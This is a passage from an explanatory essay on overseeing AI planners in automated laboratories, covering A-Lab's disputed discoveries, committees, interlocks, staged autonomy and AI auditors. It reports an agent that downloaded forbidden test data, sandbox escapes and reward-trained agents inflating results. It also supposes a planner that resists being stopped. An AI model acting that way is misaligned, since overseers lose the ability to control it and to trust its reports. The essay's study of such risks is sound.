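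The extra beats were largely a sign of damaged heart muscle. Suppressing them did not repair the muscle, and the drugs could trigger other, deadlier rhythms. If CAST had used suppression of extra beats as its endpoint, the drugs would have passed no matter how it corrected for multiple testing.

### When a campaign optimises its assay

Nearly every campaign pursues a surrogate for its real goal, usually the result of an assay, a laboratory test that measures one property of a sample. The hypothetical catalyst search measured how much methanol each recipe produced per hour, but a factory needs a catalyst that lasts for months. A recipe that produces methanol quickly for a day and then clogs with carbon could win both the search and the final test.

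A simple model shows how selection makes this worse. Suppose that

reading = true value + artefact + random error

where the artefact is whatever else about a candidate affects the assay, such as a compound's own glow. Let the true values and the artefacts vary equally across 1,000 candidates, with a standard deviation of 1 each, and ignore random error. If both follow normal distributions, the highest reading will be about 4.6 on average, and half of that will be artefact. If the artefacts vary twice as much as the true values, the highest reading will be about 7.2, of which only about 1.4 is real. The campaign will appear to be doing better when it is in fact doing worse.

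A planner also learns from its readings. If glowing compounds score well, its model will predict high scores for similar compounds, and the planner will propose more of them. After ten rounds, the campaign may be selecting compounds mainly because they glow.

Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a useless compound's glow adds 3 units to its reading, and random error has a standard deviation of 6. In a single reading, the added 3 units are hard to distinguish from random error. Averaging 100 readings reduces the standard error to 0.6, so the useless compound appears to have an effect five standard errors above zero, which is the threshold particle physicists require for a discovery.

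### What A-Lab reported

The best-known dispute over who should judge a campaign's results is about A-Lab, the robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley. Its team, led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder, worked with Google DeepMind. The team originally claimed that the lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days out of 58 attempted, a success rate of 71%, according to Chemistry World (2024).

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the laboratory tried to make compounds that computer calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. Software trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine.

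The regular layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks. Two machine-learning models compared each pattern with those expected from candidate structures. Other software then ran a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern best fits the measured one. If the target seemed to make up more than half of the product, A-Lab counted the attempt as a success. If not, a planning algorithm used the reading to propose another recipe. The laboratory tried 353 recipes in all.

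The same automated reading therefore determined both the next experiment and whether the last one counted as a success. If it misidentified a familiar compound as the target, the planner would stop searching and the campaign would record a false discovery.

### How Leeman and colleagues re-examined it

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on social media soon after the paper came out. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then contacted him, and they worked through the analysis with colleagues. They published the result in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

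They converted the published graphs back into numbers. Their software had trouble picking out the green dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed the measurements by adding the fitted curve to the leftover error. They then ran their own refinements with the same program that A-Lab had used, and checked whether known compounds could explain each sample's pattern.

They examined all 43 compounds that the original paper claimed, two of which had needed human help. Seven of the 43 made up less than half of their samples. Among the other 36, Leeman and colleagues found problems with 35, and some had several:

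| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the pattern very badly, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms are arranged in the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified, but others had already reported it | 3 |

The most common problem is that the databases of predictions list ordered structures, in which each element has its own positions in the crystal, but in many real materials two similar elements share the same positions at random. A disordered compound may have been in the literature for decades while its ordered version is only a computer prediction.

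One target, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how an expert can tell the predicted structure from a random mixture. The predicted structure keeps magnesium and nickel apart, which should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had none there. The atomic spacing was also about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's to nickel oxide's. That is the spacing expected in a random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, a kind of material chemists had studied for years.

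Sometimes A-Lab's measurement could not have settled the question. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would distinguish the new structure from a known one lies at 9.3 degrees, and the scans started at 10. For a compound of lead, tin and antimony, the two structures give almost identical patterns, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays nearly equally. Repeating either scan a thousand times would have left the same doubt. (The lead compound belongs to the family of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.)

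Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had made three compounds as predicted, 5% of its targets. Other chemists had already reported all three, so Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The data they recovered from graphs were worse than the originals, and they didn't claim that their own fits were definitive. But anyone who claims a new material has to show that known materials can't explain the evidence, and the recovered data were good enough to show that A-Lab's claims didn't meet this requirement.

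### The reply and the correction

Ceder replied on LinkedIn in December 2023, before the full critique appeared. He offered more data that he argued confirmed the compounds, and VentureBeat described the data as evidence that the compounds contained the right ingredients. He accepted that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The team also argued that the materials were new to A-Lab. Leeman and colleagues answered that this made the words "novel materials" in the paper's title highly misleading, and that the data didn't prove that the predicted compounds could be made at all.

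*Author Correction*, published in Nature in 2026, acknowledges that readers could misinterpret the novelty claim, which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues had meant to cover only what was new to the prediction platform. They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, upheld 36 of the remaining 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked the reanalysis. The official result is now 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63%.

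In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede the critics' point about novelty, but the two groups still disagree substantially about what A-Lab made. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces an ordered or a partially disordered version of the target. They report that the patterns of all 36 successes fit satisfactorily only if the target is included. Leeman and colleagues don't accept a disordered compound as the predicted one, because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. Both groups could be right about the patterns of many samples, because a pattern may require a structure with the target's general shape, and a known disordered compound may have that shape.

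So the score depends heavily on the endpoint. Before the first sample was made, a trial sponsor would have had to specify whether disordered products counted and which known compounds the analysis had to rule out. A-Lab's team instead switched to disordered structures for some targets when it suspected that disorder explained a poor fit. That may have been the correct reading of the samples, but it changed the endpoint after the team had seen the data.

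A stricter endpoint is workable. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) counted a prediction as successful only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the ingredients together, and only three clearly met this standard. They also describe an earlier team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, in a family where chemists have good intuitions about stability. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the chemistry differed, but the second shows that a project can succeed under a strict definition.

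Their work exposed a second surrogate. A-Lab had treated a compound as new if the Materials Project, a public database, marked it "theoretical". Di Gianluca and colleagues found that one of their own targets carried this label although another standard database listed it as known. They discovered three previously reported compounds among their targets only after searching the literature more thoroughly. A database label is an easy substitute for that search, but a planner that selects for novelty will tend to pick known compounds that the database wrongly marks as theoretical.

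Errors like these also spread. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of the field, repeats the figure of 41 new compounds from 58 targets. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that each study state whether it reports a design, a material someone has made, a measured property or a confirmed claim. Readers would then at least know which kind of success a number refers to.

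### Agents that try to break the claim

If AI makes it easy to build a case for a result, it should also make it easy to attack one. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) contrasts data analysis with programming. An AI agent that writes software can run each version against a set of tests, which rule out bad versions and narrow the range of possible answers. An agent that analyses a fixed dataset has no such check. Each new way of cleaning the data or choosing a model gives it another plausible explanation, and only a new experiment can rule any of them out.

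In one demonstration, two agents analyzed the same American health survey under opposite instructions. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other had to find no relationship. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second reported an effect close to zero, with a p-value of 0.855.

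The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.050 points to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was less precise, so it could have missed a small effect. The effect is also tiny on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Still, someone who read only one report would come away with the opposite impression from someone who read only the other, and neither agent had to do anything that a reviewer would call misconduct.

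Fa and Culjak therefore propose a "falsification-first standard" for claims that agents help draw from existing data. Each claim should come with the best available attempts to refute it, including tests for bias in who was studied, measurement errors and other explanations. Journals should require authors to submit an analysis that others can run, and encourage reviewers to use an agent to try to break the main claim. Scientists have always known that they should test their claims this way, but they preferred to spend the time on their next paper. An agent that can produce an analysis with very little effort can produce a refutation just as easily.

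The economic argument is persuasive, but the standard needs its own rules. An agent that runs many checks on a sound claim will probably raise a false alarm by chance, and authors could then dismiss any inconvenient result as bad luck. An agent could also satisfy the standard with weak checks that are unlikely to find a flaw, particularly if the same model wrote the claim and has the same blind spots when checking it. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which failed checks would be enough to reject the claim.

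Fa and Culjak expect the problem to be temporary, because agents with access to automated laboratories will be able to run experiments that distinguish between rival explanations. A-Lab is a reason to doubt that access is enough. It ran hundreds of physical experiments, but in several cases the results couldn't distinguish its explanation from the obvious alternative. For example, a scan that starts at 10 degrees can't detect a peak at 9.3 degrees, so it can't refute a claim that depends on that peak.

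### What could replace a fixed endpoint?

A campaign in its exploratory phase will often need to change assays as results come in, so it can't always use a single endpoint fixed at the start. Several other safeguards can provide some of the protection that a fixed endpoint would.

A separate assay gives the most protection against artefacts. In the model where true values and artefacts vary equally, the best of 1,000 candidates reads 4.6 on the first assay. On a second assay whose artefacts have unrelated causes, it would read about 2.3 on average, its true value. For a glowing compound, the second assay might weigh the reaction's product instead of measuring light. It would not help with a compound that distorts both assays in the same way, for example by sticking to every protein it touches.

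The laboratory also has to keep the second assay's results from the planner. Once those results feed into the choice of experiments, the planner starts optimising for that assay too, and the assay's artefacts begin to accumulate among the best candidates. Sargsyan hid held-back data from AI-written code for the same reason. A sensible laboratory would run the second assay on some randomly chosen candidates as well as the best ones. The random candidates would show whether the two assays generally agree, and comparing them with the best ones would show whether that agreement breaks down among candidates the planner has pushed to extremes.

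Blinded analysis addresses a different problem, the bias towards reading a doubtful result favourably. Software can have this bias too if it is told which answer counts as success. A laboratory could give the program an X-ray pattern and a list of possible structures, including known ones, without revealing which was the target. It could also include samples of known disordered compounds labelled with the names of predicted ones. If the program reported a discovery for 30% of these decoys, nobody should believe its other discoveries without a further check.

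Blinding can't correct for a faulty instrument. OPERA's physicists analyzed their neutrino data blind, leaving out important calibrations until they had settled the method, but a faulty cable connection still gave them the wrong speed. They found the fault only by searching the equipment, and measurements from ICARUS, a separate detector in the same underground laboratory, showed that the neutrinos weren't travelling faster than light.

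ICARUS is an example of outside replication, which can catch both equipment faults and favourable interpretations because the second team has its own equipment and no reputation to protect. The benefit depends on how much the second team changes. If another laboratory had bought A-Lab's robots, installed its software and used its definition of success, it would probably have confirmed most of the 41 compounds. Leeman and colleagues used A-Lab's own data and the same refinement program, but reached a very different answer because they tested known compounds as alternative explanations for the data.

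That makes expert judgement hard to leave out for now. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that until AI systems can handle mixed sites in crystals, a knowledgeable person needs to decide what a laboratory has made. But Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) warn in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* that young scientists who train in automated laboratories may never get the practical experience they need to know when to distrust a result.

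These methods do not determine the ultimate purpose of a campaign. A laboratory can measure methanol output in three independent ways and still learn nothing about how long the catalyst lasts. Before the confirmatory test, someone has to write down the outcome that buyers or patients care about, and then either measure it, as CAST's investigators did by counting deaths, or acknowledge that the claim concerns a surrogate.

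### Does a planner have an interest in the result?

A trial sponsor has a conflict of interest because it loses money if its drug fails. An AI planner has no financial stake, but it can still have a conflict if something in its design makes favourable results more likely than the truth would justify.

A planner that follows an explicit formula, such as "test the recipe with the largest expected improvement", poses a limited risk. It will drift towards artefacts because they raise the readings, but it can't reinterpret a reading or drop an inconvenient sample. The risk grows when an LLM agent also writes the analysis and decides when to stop. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that preceded a reward more likely. If the reward depends on the number of hits, training will strengthen generous interpretation of doubtful data along with skilful chemistry,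 because both produce hits.

Rewarding the agent only for hits that pass an independent test would reduce the problem. It would also make that test a target for the agent, so the laboratory would have to change or guard the test as training continued.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a more radical solution in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* They worry mainly about very capable AI agents that deceive people or resist being switched off. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty. The paper sets out a research plan and doesn't report a finished system.

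In the ideal case, Scientist AI would answer a question by consulting every theory and weighting each by its probability:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

The same probabilities can identify useful experiments. An experiment is informative if rival theories predict different results, and statisticians measure this by the expected fall in uncertainty, in bits. Suppose a recipe has given a bright reading, and it is equally likely that the crystals are bright or that the sensor is reacting to something else. If the laboratory repeats the test on the same sensor, both theories predict another bright reading, so the expected gain is zero. If a different type of sensor would give a bright reading 90% of the time when the crystals are bright and 10% of the time when they aren't, the expected gain from using it is about 0.53 bits.

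A planner that chose experiments only for the information they provide would therefore choose the second assay without being instructed to. A planner that seeks high readings has no such reason to choose it, and might instead make more recipes that score well on the first sensor. The formula for self-driving laboratories combines usefulness, information, cost and risk, and Scientist AI would drop the usefulness term. It would value a disappointing result as much as an exciting one if both were equally informative.

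Training the planner to state accurate probabilities would remove one conflict of interest. A trial's statistician should get the same pay whether or not the drug works, and similarly, this training would give the planner no reason to report that a candidate was good when the evidence was poor. A system trained this way could also judge a campaign that another system plans, by estimating from the full log how likely each claim is to be true. Bengio and colleagues suggest a related role for such a system as a guardrail against AI agents.

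### What a planner without goals would leave unsolved

Even with a disinterested planner, the people who run the campaign would have their own goals, and they would decide which questions to ask, which results to enter and which experiments to fund. If a company entered only its successful runs, even a perfect calculation would overstate how well its catalyst works. The company could also ask which experiment was most likely to impress investors, and an honest system would answer. Laboratories would therefore still need regulation, just as trial sponsors still need it when they use independent statisticians.

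A system without goals can also be wrong about the world. The figure of 0.53 bits depended on someone having thought of the faulty sensor. If every theory a planner considers assumes ordered crystals, as the materials databases do, it will assign no value to a test for disorder. An impartial program with the wrong list of structures could have made most of the mistakes that Leeman and colleagues found at A-Lab.

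The more troubling objection is that planning may reintroduce goals. Choosing one informative experiment at a time is often inefficient, because some experiments are valuable only in combination. For example, a laboratory learns nothing about a new recipe by measuring the standard catalyst, and it may learn little about whether the new recipe is an improvement until it has measured both. A planner that looks one step ahead could undervalue both measurements. To do better, it has to compare whole sequences of experiments and choose the one that yields the most knowledge by the end.

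Over a long enough sequence of experiments, choosing measurements for the information they yield begins to look like pursuing a goal. A plan that yields the most information over a year might start by securing more reagents, extending the budget or keeping the laboratory running when people want to stop it. Nobody would have programmed those aims, but each would help the campaign produce more information. Even a system that only answers questions can become part of an agent if someone repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve an aim and carries out the answer, and a self-driving laboratory automates this cycle.

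Limiting how far ahead the planner looks would reduce this risk but make the campaign less efficient. The loss may be modest, because a laboratory can make each step larger. For example, a planner that designs a full 96-well plate at once can account for the benefit of testing the standard and new recipes side by side without planning beyond that plate. The laboratory could then set the budget outside the planner's control and have a person or a separate program approve the next plate, which would leave the planner little opportunity to prolong the campaign.

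Developers may be unable to build a goal-free system as capable as Bengio and colleagues hope, and commercial laboratories may not want one that isn't designed to pursue a product. A laboratory can take the final measurement away from the planner before these questions are settled. A second assay and a blinded reader would protect its results from both an agent trained on hits and an impartial planner that didn't account for disorder.

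## Can an independent committee oversee a campaign that runs at machine speed?

A second assay protects a campaign only if someone other than the planner holds the results and can act on them. In a clinical trial, the independent data monitoring committee (IDMC) has this role. But a fast campaign can run thousands of experiments between committee meetings.

### How a trial's committee works

ICH's E20 draft, which FDA published, describes the committee an adaptive trial should have. Together, its members need all the expertise that the planned changes require, and at least one must be a statistician with experience of interim monitoring. For the blood-pressure trial, the committee might be two cardiologists, a kidney specialist and a statistician. Members should generally have no conflict of interest, no other role in the trial and no job with the sponsor.

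A charter sets out when the committee meets, what its reports contain, how it keeps results confidential and how it reaches a recommendation. The sponsor can put the details of the adaptation rule in a confidential appendix so that people running the trial can't infer the results behind a decision.

A separate statistical group analyses the unblinded data and writes reports for the committee. Its statisticians don't sit on the committee or do other work for the trial, and ICH prefers them to come from outside the sponsor. ICH strongly recommends that nobody outside the committee and this group sees the unblinded interim results.

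The committee sends its recommendation to designated people at the sponsor who are separate from the trial team. If it recommends keeping the 10 mg dose, the sponsor should be able to do so without seeing any results. If the committee recommends stopping early, it may disclose the main findings on benefit and safety, because the sponsor has to decide whether to agree.

An AI planner can't work under this arrangement because it needs the results to run the campaign. A committee could still have sole access to the second assay, and tell the laboratory only to continue, pause or abandon a family of recipes. With three possible answers, each decision reveals at most 1.6 bits of information, which is harmless once a quarter. But if the committee answered yes or no after each of 120 experiments, the planner could receive up to 120 bits and start optimising for the second assay as well.

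### The judgement in stopping a trial

ICH observes that deciding whether to stop a trial for poor results is "usually not an algorithmic process". In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, excess deaths led the investigators to stop encainide and flecainide. They then had to decide what to do about moricizine, the third drug that suppressed extra heartbeats, which they couldn't settle by counting deaths.

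If suppressing the beats was dangerous, patients on moricizine were in danger too. If the other two drugs were at fault, stopping moricizine would have discarded a possible treatment. The investigators continued testing moricizine until excess deaths ended that part of the trial too. A program that compared each drug's deaths with a threshold could have stopped the first two drugs, but it would not have assessed what their failure implied for the third.

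### Ten experiments an hour

PoLARIS ran 120 nanoplatelet experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes. At that pace, a laboratory would complete 21,600 experiments in the 90 days between a committee's quarterly meetings. If the committee spent one minute on each, it would need 360 hours, or nine working weeks.

Most laboratories run much more slowly, because their reactions take longer and their equipment breaks down. The GPT-5 campaign at Ginkgo ran only about three rounds a quarter, each with thousands of mixtures, so a committee meeting quarterly could have examined the design of each round as a whole. The committee's workload therefore depends more on the number of separate decisions than on the number of experiments.

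ICH has a reservation about adapting a trial that enrols people faster than their results arrive. If the blood-pressure trial enrolled everyone within eight weeks, for example, nobody would yet have a twelve-week result, and it would be too late to spare anyone the worse dose. A campaign with quick measurements avoids this problem and is easy to adapt, but its speed also removes the pause in which a committee could meet.

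Even a committee that met on demand would review the data late. Trial data need cleaning and checking before an interim analysis, and ICH notes that more data can accumulate in the meantime. If cleaning and checking took two weeks, a campaign at PoLARIS's pace would run another 3,360 experiments, possibly all based on a mistake that the committee's review would find.

### Approving a batch at a time

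A laboratory could ask for approval of experiments in batches instead of one at a time. In the invented catalyst search, a reviewer would approve the 24 runs of each round together. If a batch takes 12 hours and its review takes two hours, the equipment is idle 14% of the time. A two-minute review of every six-minute experiment would leave it idle 25% of the time and require a reviewer day and night.

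Larger batches reduce waiting but let a mistake spread further. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of LLM agents that works in batches on existing data. During each batch, the agents work on their own on a limited number of tasks, usually up to 10 or 25. Between batches, a scientist reads the findings and chooses, edits or replaces the next hypothesis.

The pauses helped an economist who used the system to study home insurance in Florida and repeatedly had to correct the agents when they moved from describing costs to making claims about causes. In a genetics study, however, the agents grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so every gene beginning with "CD" counted as one family. This mistake undermined that round's conclusion, and the team discovered it only in a later audit. A reviewer who approves a sensible hypothesis can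 easily miss a mistake in how the agents will test it.

Queen and colleagues also compared a steered run with an autonomous one on predicting the effects of protein mutations. The steered run's predictions had a median rank correlation of 0.551 with the measured effects, against 0.531 for the autonomous run. The two runs used different models and budgets for part of the work, so the scientist's guidance may not explain the whole difference.

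Batch approval works best when the reviewer approves both the question and the method, and when each batch is small enough that the laboratory can throw it away if it goes wrong.

### Limits that stop the robots

A program can check every reading against a limit before the next experiment starts. The catalyst search already had one such check, a gas alarm that stopped it immediately. The laboratory could add limits on temperature, pressure, the amount of any one reagent, and unexpected changes in the standard catalyst's output.

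King recommends physical safety interlocks that are independent of the AI system. He also argues that instant safety responses need computers in the laboratory, since a signal to a distant data centre takes too long. A switch that cuts power to a heater at 300 °C works even if the planner has crashed or has selected 320 °C for the next experiment.

False alarms are the main practical difficulty. If each experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a limit by mistake, a campaign at PoLARIS's pace will stop about every four days. Staff who have to come in at night to restart it will be tempted to raise the limit. Requiring two bad readings in a row would cut false alarms to about one every 11 years, if the errors are independent. This is reasonable for a sensor that may be drifting, but a toxic gas reading should stop the campaign the first time.

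A laboratory could let people override a rule that stops a search when it seems unlikely to succeed, as ICH recommends for trials. For a safety limit, the laboratory should let the program stop the campaign but require a person to restart it. Neither rule can detect a problem that nobody thought to measure. A-Lab's disputed crystals, for example, would not have set off any alarm, because the automated analysis reported success.

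### Earning autonomy in stages

Drug developers first test a new medicine at low doses in a few volunteers, then move to larger trials if the results justify it. A laboratory could gradually give an AI planner more freedom in the same way.

King proposes that oversight should change with the evidence. He thinks the right amount of autonomy depends on how well the system has performed, how uncertain the situation is, whether an action is reversible and how bad a mistake would be. A laboratory might let an AI system choose routine experiments while a person still approves hazardous or irreversible ones. King doesn't value autonomy for its own sake and would prefer a supervised system that acts safely to an unrestricted one with the same scientific output.

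The following scheme is an invented example of how a laboratory could apply this.

| Stage | What the planner may do | What it must achieve to move up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose experiments, each of which a chemist approves | 300 proposals in a row without a serious mistake |
| 2 | Run approved batches of 24 in small quantities | 50 batches without a safety stop, with a second assay confirming the best results |
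| 3 | Run continuously within a fixed space, under automatic limits | A full quarter in which checks of sampled decisions find no serious mistake |
| 4 | Use larger quantities, and add ingredients from an approved list | — |

If 300 consecutive proposals contained no serious mistakes, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the mistake rate is below 1%. It would need about 3,000 to show that the rate is below 0.1%. A chemist who spent five minutes on each proposal would need 25 hours to check 300 and 250 hours to check 3,000. The catalyst search has only 480 runs, so it would use most of them in the first stage. The scheme makes more sense for a laboratory that uses the same planner in many campaigns.

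This scheme also suits a committee that meets quarterly. The committee would decide only whether the planner should move up a stage, stay or go back, and it would have months of evidence to consider. King suggests that before institutions deploy an autonomous system, they draw up a responsibility map that lists who may authorise each type of experiment, who can suspend the system and who investigates failures. The map could cover much of what a trial committee's charter covers.

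The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug remains the same molecule from one trial to the next, while a planner changes whenever its provider updates the model. A planner's good record in making crystals is also little evidence of good judgement in growing bacteria. It should therefore return to an earlier stage when its model is updated or it moves to a new field. The laboratory also needs to record how often people stepped in. King warns against crediting a system with autonomy when experts have been quietly repairing its reasoning.

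### Checking a sample of decisions

A committee doesn't have to read every decision. It can review a sample, as tax authorities do with returns. Sampling works better for common problems than for rare ones. If a recurring fault affects 5% of a planner's decisions, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. But if only 22 of the 21,600 decisions in a quarter are dangerous, a random sample of 300 has only about a 26% chance of including any of them.

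The committee's staff can improve their odds of catching dangerous decisions by focusing on those where a mistake would do the most harm. They might read every decision that involves a new ingredient, a larger quantity or a result far from the model's prediction. Suppose these make up 2% of the total, or 432 decisions, and include 15 of the 22 dangerous ones. Staff who read all 432 would see those 15, while a random sample of the same size would include fewer than one dangerous decision on average.

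The staff should still sample some of the remaining decisions at random, because their idea of what is risky may be wrong. The planner should not calculate its own risk scores or know in advance which decisions the staff will read. Sampling decisions after the experiments have run can't prevent harm from a single experiment, so the laboratory also needs limits or prior approval.

### Can an AI auditor read everything?

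An AI auditor could read the whole log. To test whether one helps human reviewers, Queen and colleagues had AI agents write up an intermediate version of DiscoveryAgent's work on protein mutations as a research paper. LLMs then suggested ways to misrepresent the results. The team removed the easiest errors and those that nobody could reasonably find in an hour, which left 36 in the paper.

Eight reviewers each had an hour to look for errors. Four, chosen at random, had the paper and the code but could not use AI tools. The other four also had the full record of the agents' work and an AI auditor that could search it without changing anything. Reviewers with the auditor found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the others.

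The advantage was large, but its exact size is very uncertain. Each group had only four people, and the averages come from 14 finds with the auditor and one without it, so one more find in the manual group would have halved the ratio. The manual reviewers also had neither the agents' records nor AI help, so the experiment can't separate the value of the auditor from that of the records or an ordinary AI assistant. Even the reviewers with the auditor missed about 90% of the planted errors.

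In another test, AI models audited without human help. Each received 50 claims from a project to classify variable stars, and the researchers had altered 25 of the claims. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.965 on F1, a measure that combines the share of false claims caught with the share of flagged claims that are false. Without the research records, it scored 0.268.

How a system organises its records also mattered. Auditors did worse with the records of two other AI systems. In one case, all three auditors missed that a report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The records contained the evidence, but it was scattered across separate experiments. A laboratory that plans to use an AI auditor should therefore link each claim to its evidence from the start.

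A real campaign would probably have a much smaller share of false claims than this test did. Suppose an auditor catches 96.5% of false claims and wrongly flags 3.5% of sound ones. These rates would give the same F1 score if half the claims were false. But if only 1% of 21,600 claims were false, the auditor would catch about 208 of them and wrongly flag about 750 sound ones. People would have to investigate nearly 1,000 flagged claims, almost four-fifths of them sound.

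An auditor found a serious fault in DiscoveryAgent, which had downloaded test data during one run despite instructions to avoid it. The auditor traced some stored predictions to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers returned to a version saved before that round, tightened the restrictions and continued. A physical laboratory can restore its software this way, but it can't recover used reagents or undo a leak.

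Queen and colleagues note that their test measured whether auditors could find errors in research records, not whether the science was correct. An auditor comparing A-Lab's original paper with its log might have found that they agreed, because the automated analysis had produced the disputed identifications in both. Robots add another source of error. King notes that a record of a command to dispense 100 microlitres is weaker evidence than a balance reading or camera image confirming that the volume was dispensed. DiscoveryAgent only analyses data, so its results don't show how well an auditor would detect a blocked pipette.

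### When the auditor and the planner share a model

A member of a trial committee is independent if they have no stake in the result and no part in running the trial. An AI auditor can meet both conditions and still make the same mistakes as the planner if it is a copy of the same model or learned from the same texts. King warns that two correlated judgements are not independent confirmation, and he considers review by another language model insufficient to establish a scientific claim.

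A laboratory can plant errors to measure how often the planner's model and a separate auditor miss the same ones. Suppose it plants 100 errors, and the model misses 20 when checking its own work, while the auditor also misses 20. If their misses were independent, the auditor would catch about 16 of the 20 that the model missed. If they had 15 misses in common, it would catch only five. The auditor's overall accuracy is 80% in both cases, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much protection the auditor adds.

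Using models from different companies should help. In the test with altered claims, Queen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models as auditors because Anthropic's Claude models had inserted the errors. Claude also did most of DiscoveryAgent's work. But these models are trained on much of the same scientific literature, so they may all overlook a compound's disordered form if the literature describes only the ordered one.

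King would make the systems differ more, by using different training data, different ways of representing knowledge, and critics designed to attack a claim. When systems disagree, he would look for an experiment that could settle the question instead of averaging their answers. A laboratory could, for example, pair an LLM auditor with a simple program that checks units, totals and physical limits. The program would miss most conceptual errors, but there is no reason to expect it to miss the same errors as the LLM.

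### Should people approve every consequential step?

Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who develops AI systems for laboratories, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that people should set the objectives and constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results. He recommends telling an AI system to get human approval for any action not stated in the protocol. His reasons include recent cases of AI systems escaping their sandboxes and the tendency of LLMs to invent citations when they can't find an answer. He thinks the risk of physical harm is currently fairly low, partly because making a product still involves many human steps. If he is right, removing those steps to save time would also remove a protection against harm.

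The opposing view is that approval becomes a formality when there is too much to approve. King argues that requiring approval for every machine action may slow research without making it more reliable. Sign-off at the end of an automated process can create an illusion of accountability if the person signing lacks the information, time, authority or competence to intervene.

At one request every six minutes, a reviewer would handle 80 in an eight-hour shift. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, she would work for more than 12 shifts, on average, before seeing one. King warns that people become less vigilant after repeatedly seeing accurate outputs, so her attention might have wandered by then.

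King's best evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments. On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were most common in decision-making tasks. Adding a person often made the results worse when the AI was already better, while combinations did better when the person was stronger.

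These results are evidence against assuming that adding a person always improves a decision. They don't show whether people should be able to veto dangerous experiments, because average performance on a task is a poor measure of how often someone prevents a rare disaster. Cong's examples show that AI systems can exceed their instructions, but not that a human approver would have stopped them. Neither Cong nor King gives figures for how the quality of laboratory approvals changes with the number of requests.

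In practice, the two positions are fairly close. Cong would let AI systems handle routine work within a protocol, and King wants mandatory human authorisation for high-risk experiments. They disagree mostly about how many steps count as consequential. In the Ginkgo campaign, GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new reagents over six months, or about one a week. A chemist could spend an hour considering whether each one might react with something else in the mixture. She could not give the same attention to 29,527 mixtures, and most of them wouldn't have needed it.

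A laboratory can check whether approval has become a formality by occasionally sending the reviewer a proposal that she should reject, and making sure that the robots never receive it. Airports test their security staff similarly by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. If the reviewer approves six of 20 such proposals, the laboratory should send her fewer requests or stop counting her approval as a safeguard.

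## What do research ethics protect when no one is enrolled?

A reviewer can reject a dangerous proposal only if she knows which dangers to look for. For a clinical trial, she starts with the participants, because most of research ethics concerns what researchers owe them. AI-planned experiments on crystals or yeast have no participants, but they can still hurt people.

### The three Belmont principles

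American research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report of 1979, which the US Department of Health and Human Services has put online in full as *Read the Belmont Report*. Congress set up the commission that wrote it after a scandal over a study in Tuskegee, Alabama. For decades, government researchers had watched syphilis progress in poor Black men. They withheld an effective treatment long after it became generally available, because treating the men would have interrupted the study.

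The commission's first principle was respect for persons, which holds that people should make their own decisions if they are able to and be protected if they are not. Researchers therefore need informed consent, which means giving people the relevant facts, making sure they understand them, and not pressuring them to agree.

The second was beneficence, a duty to avoid harm, maximize likely benefits and minimize likely harms. Before a study starts, a committee has to weigh its risks against its benefits and ask whether it needs human subjects at all. The third was justice, which requires researchers to select participants fairly. They shouldn't recruit prisoners or very poor patients just because such people are easy to find or manipulate.

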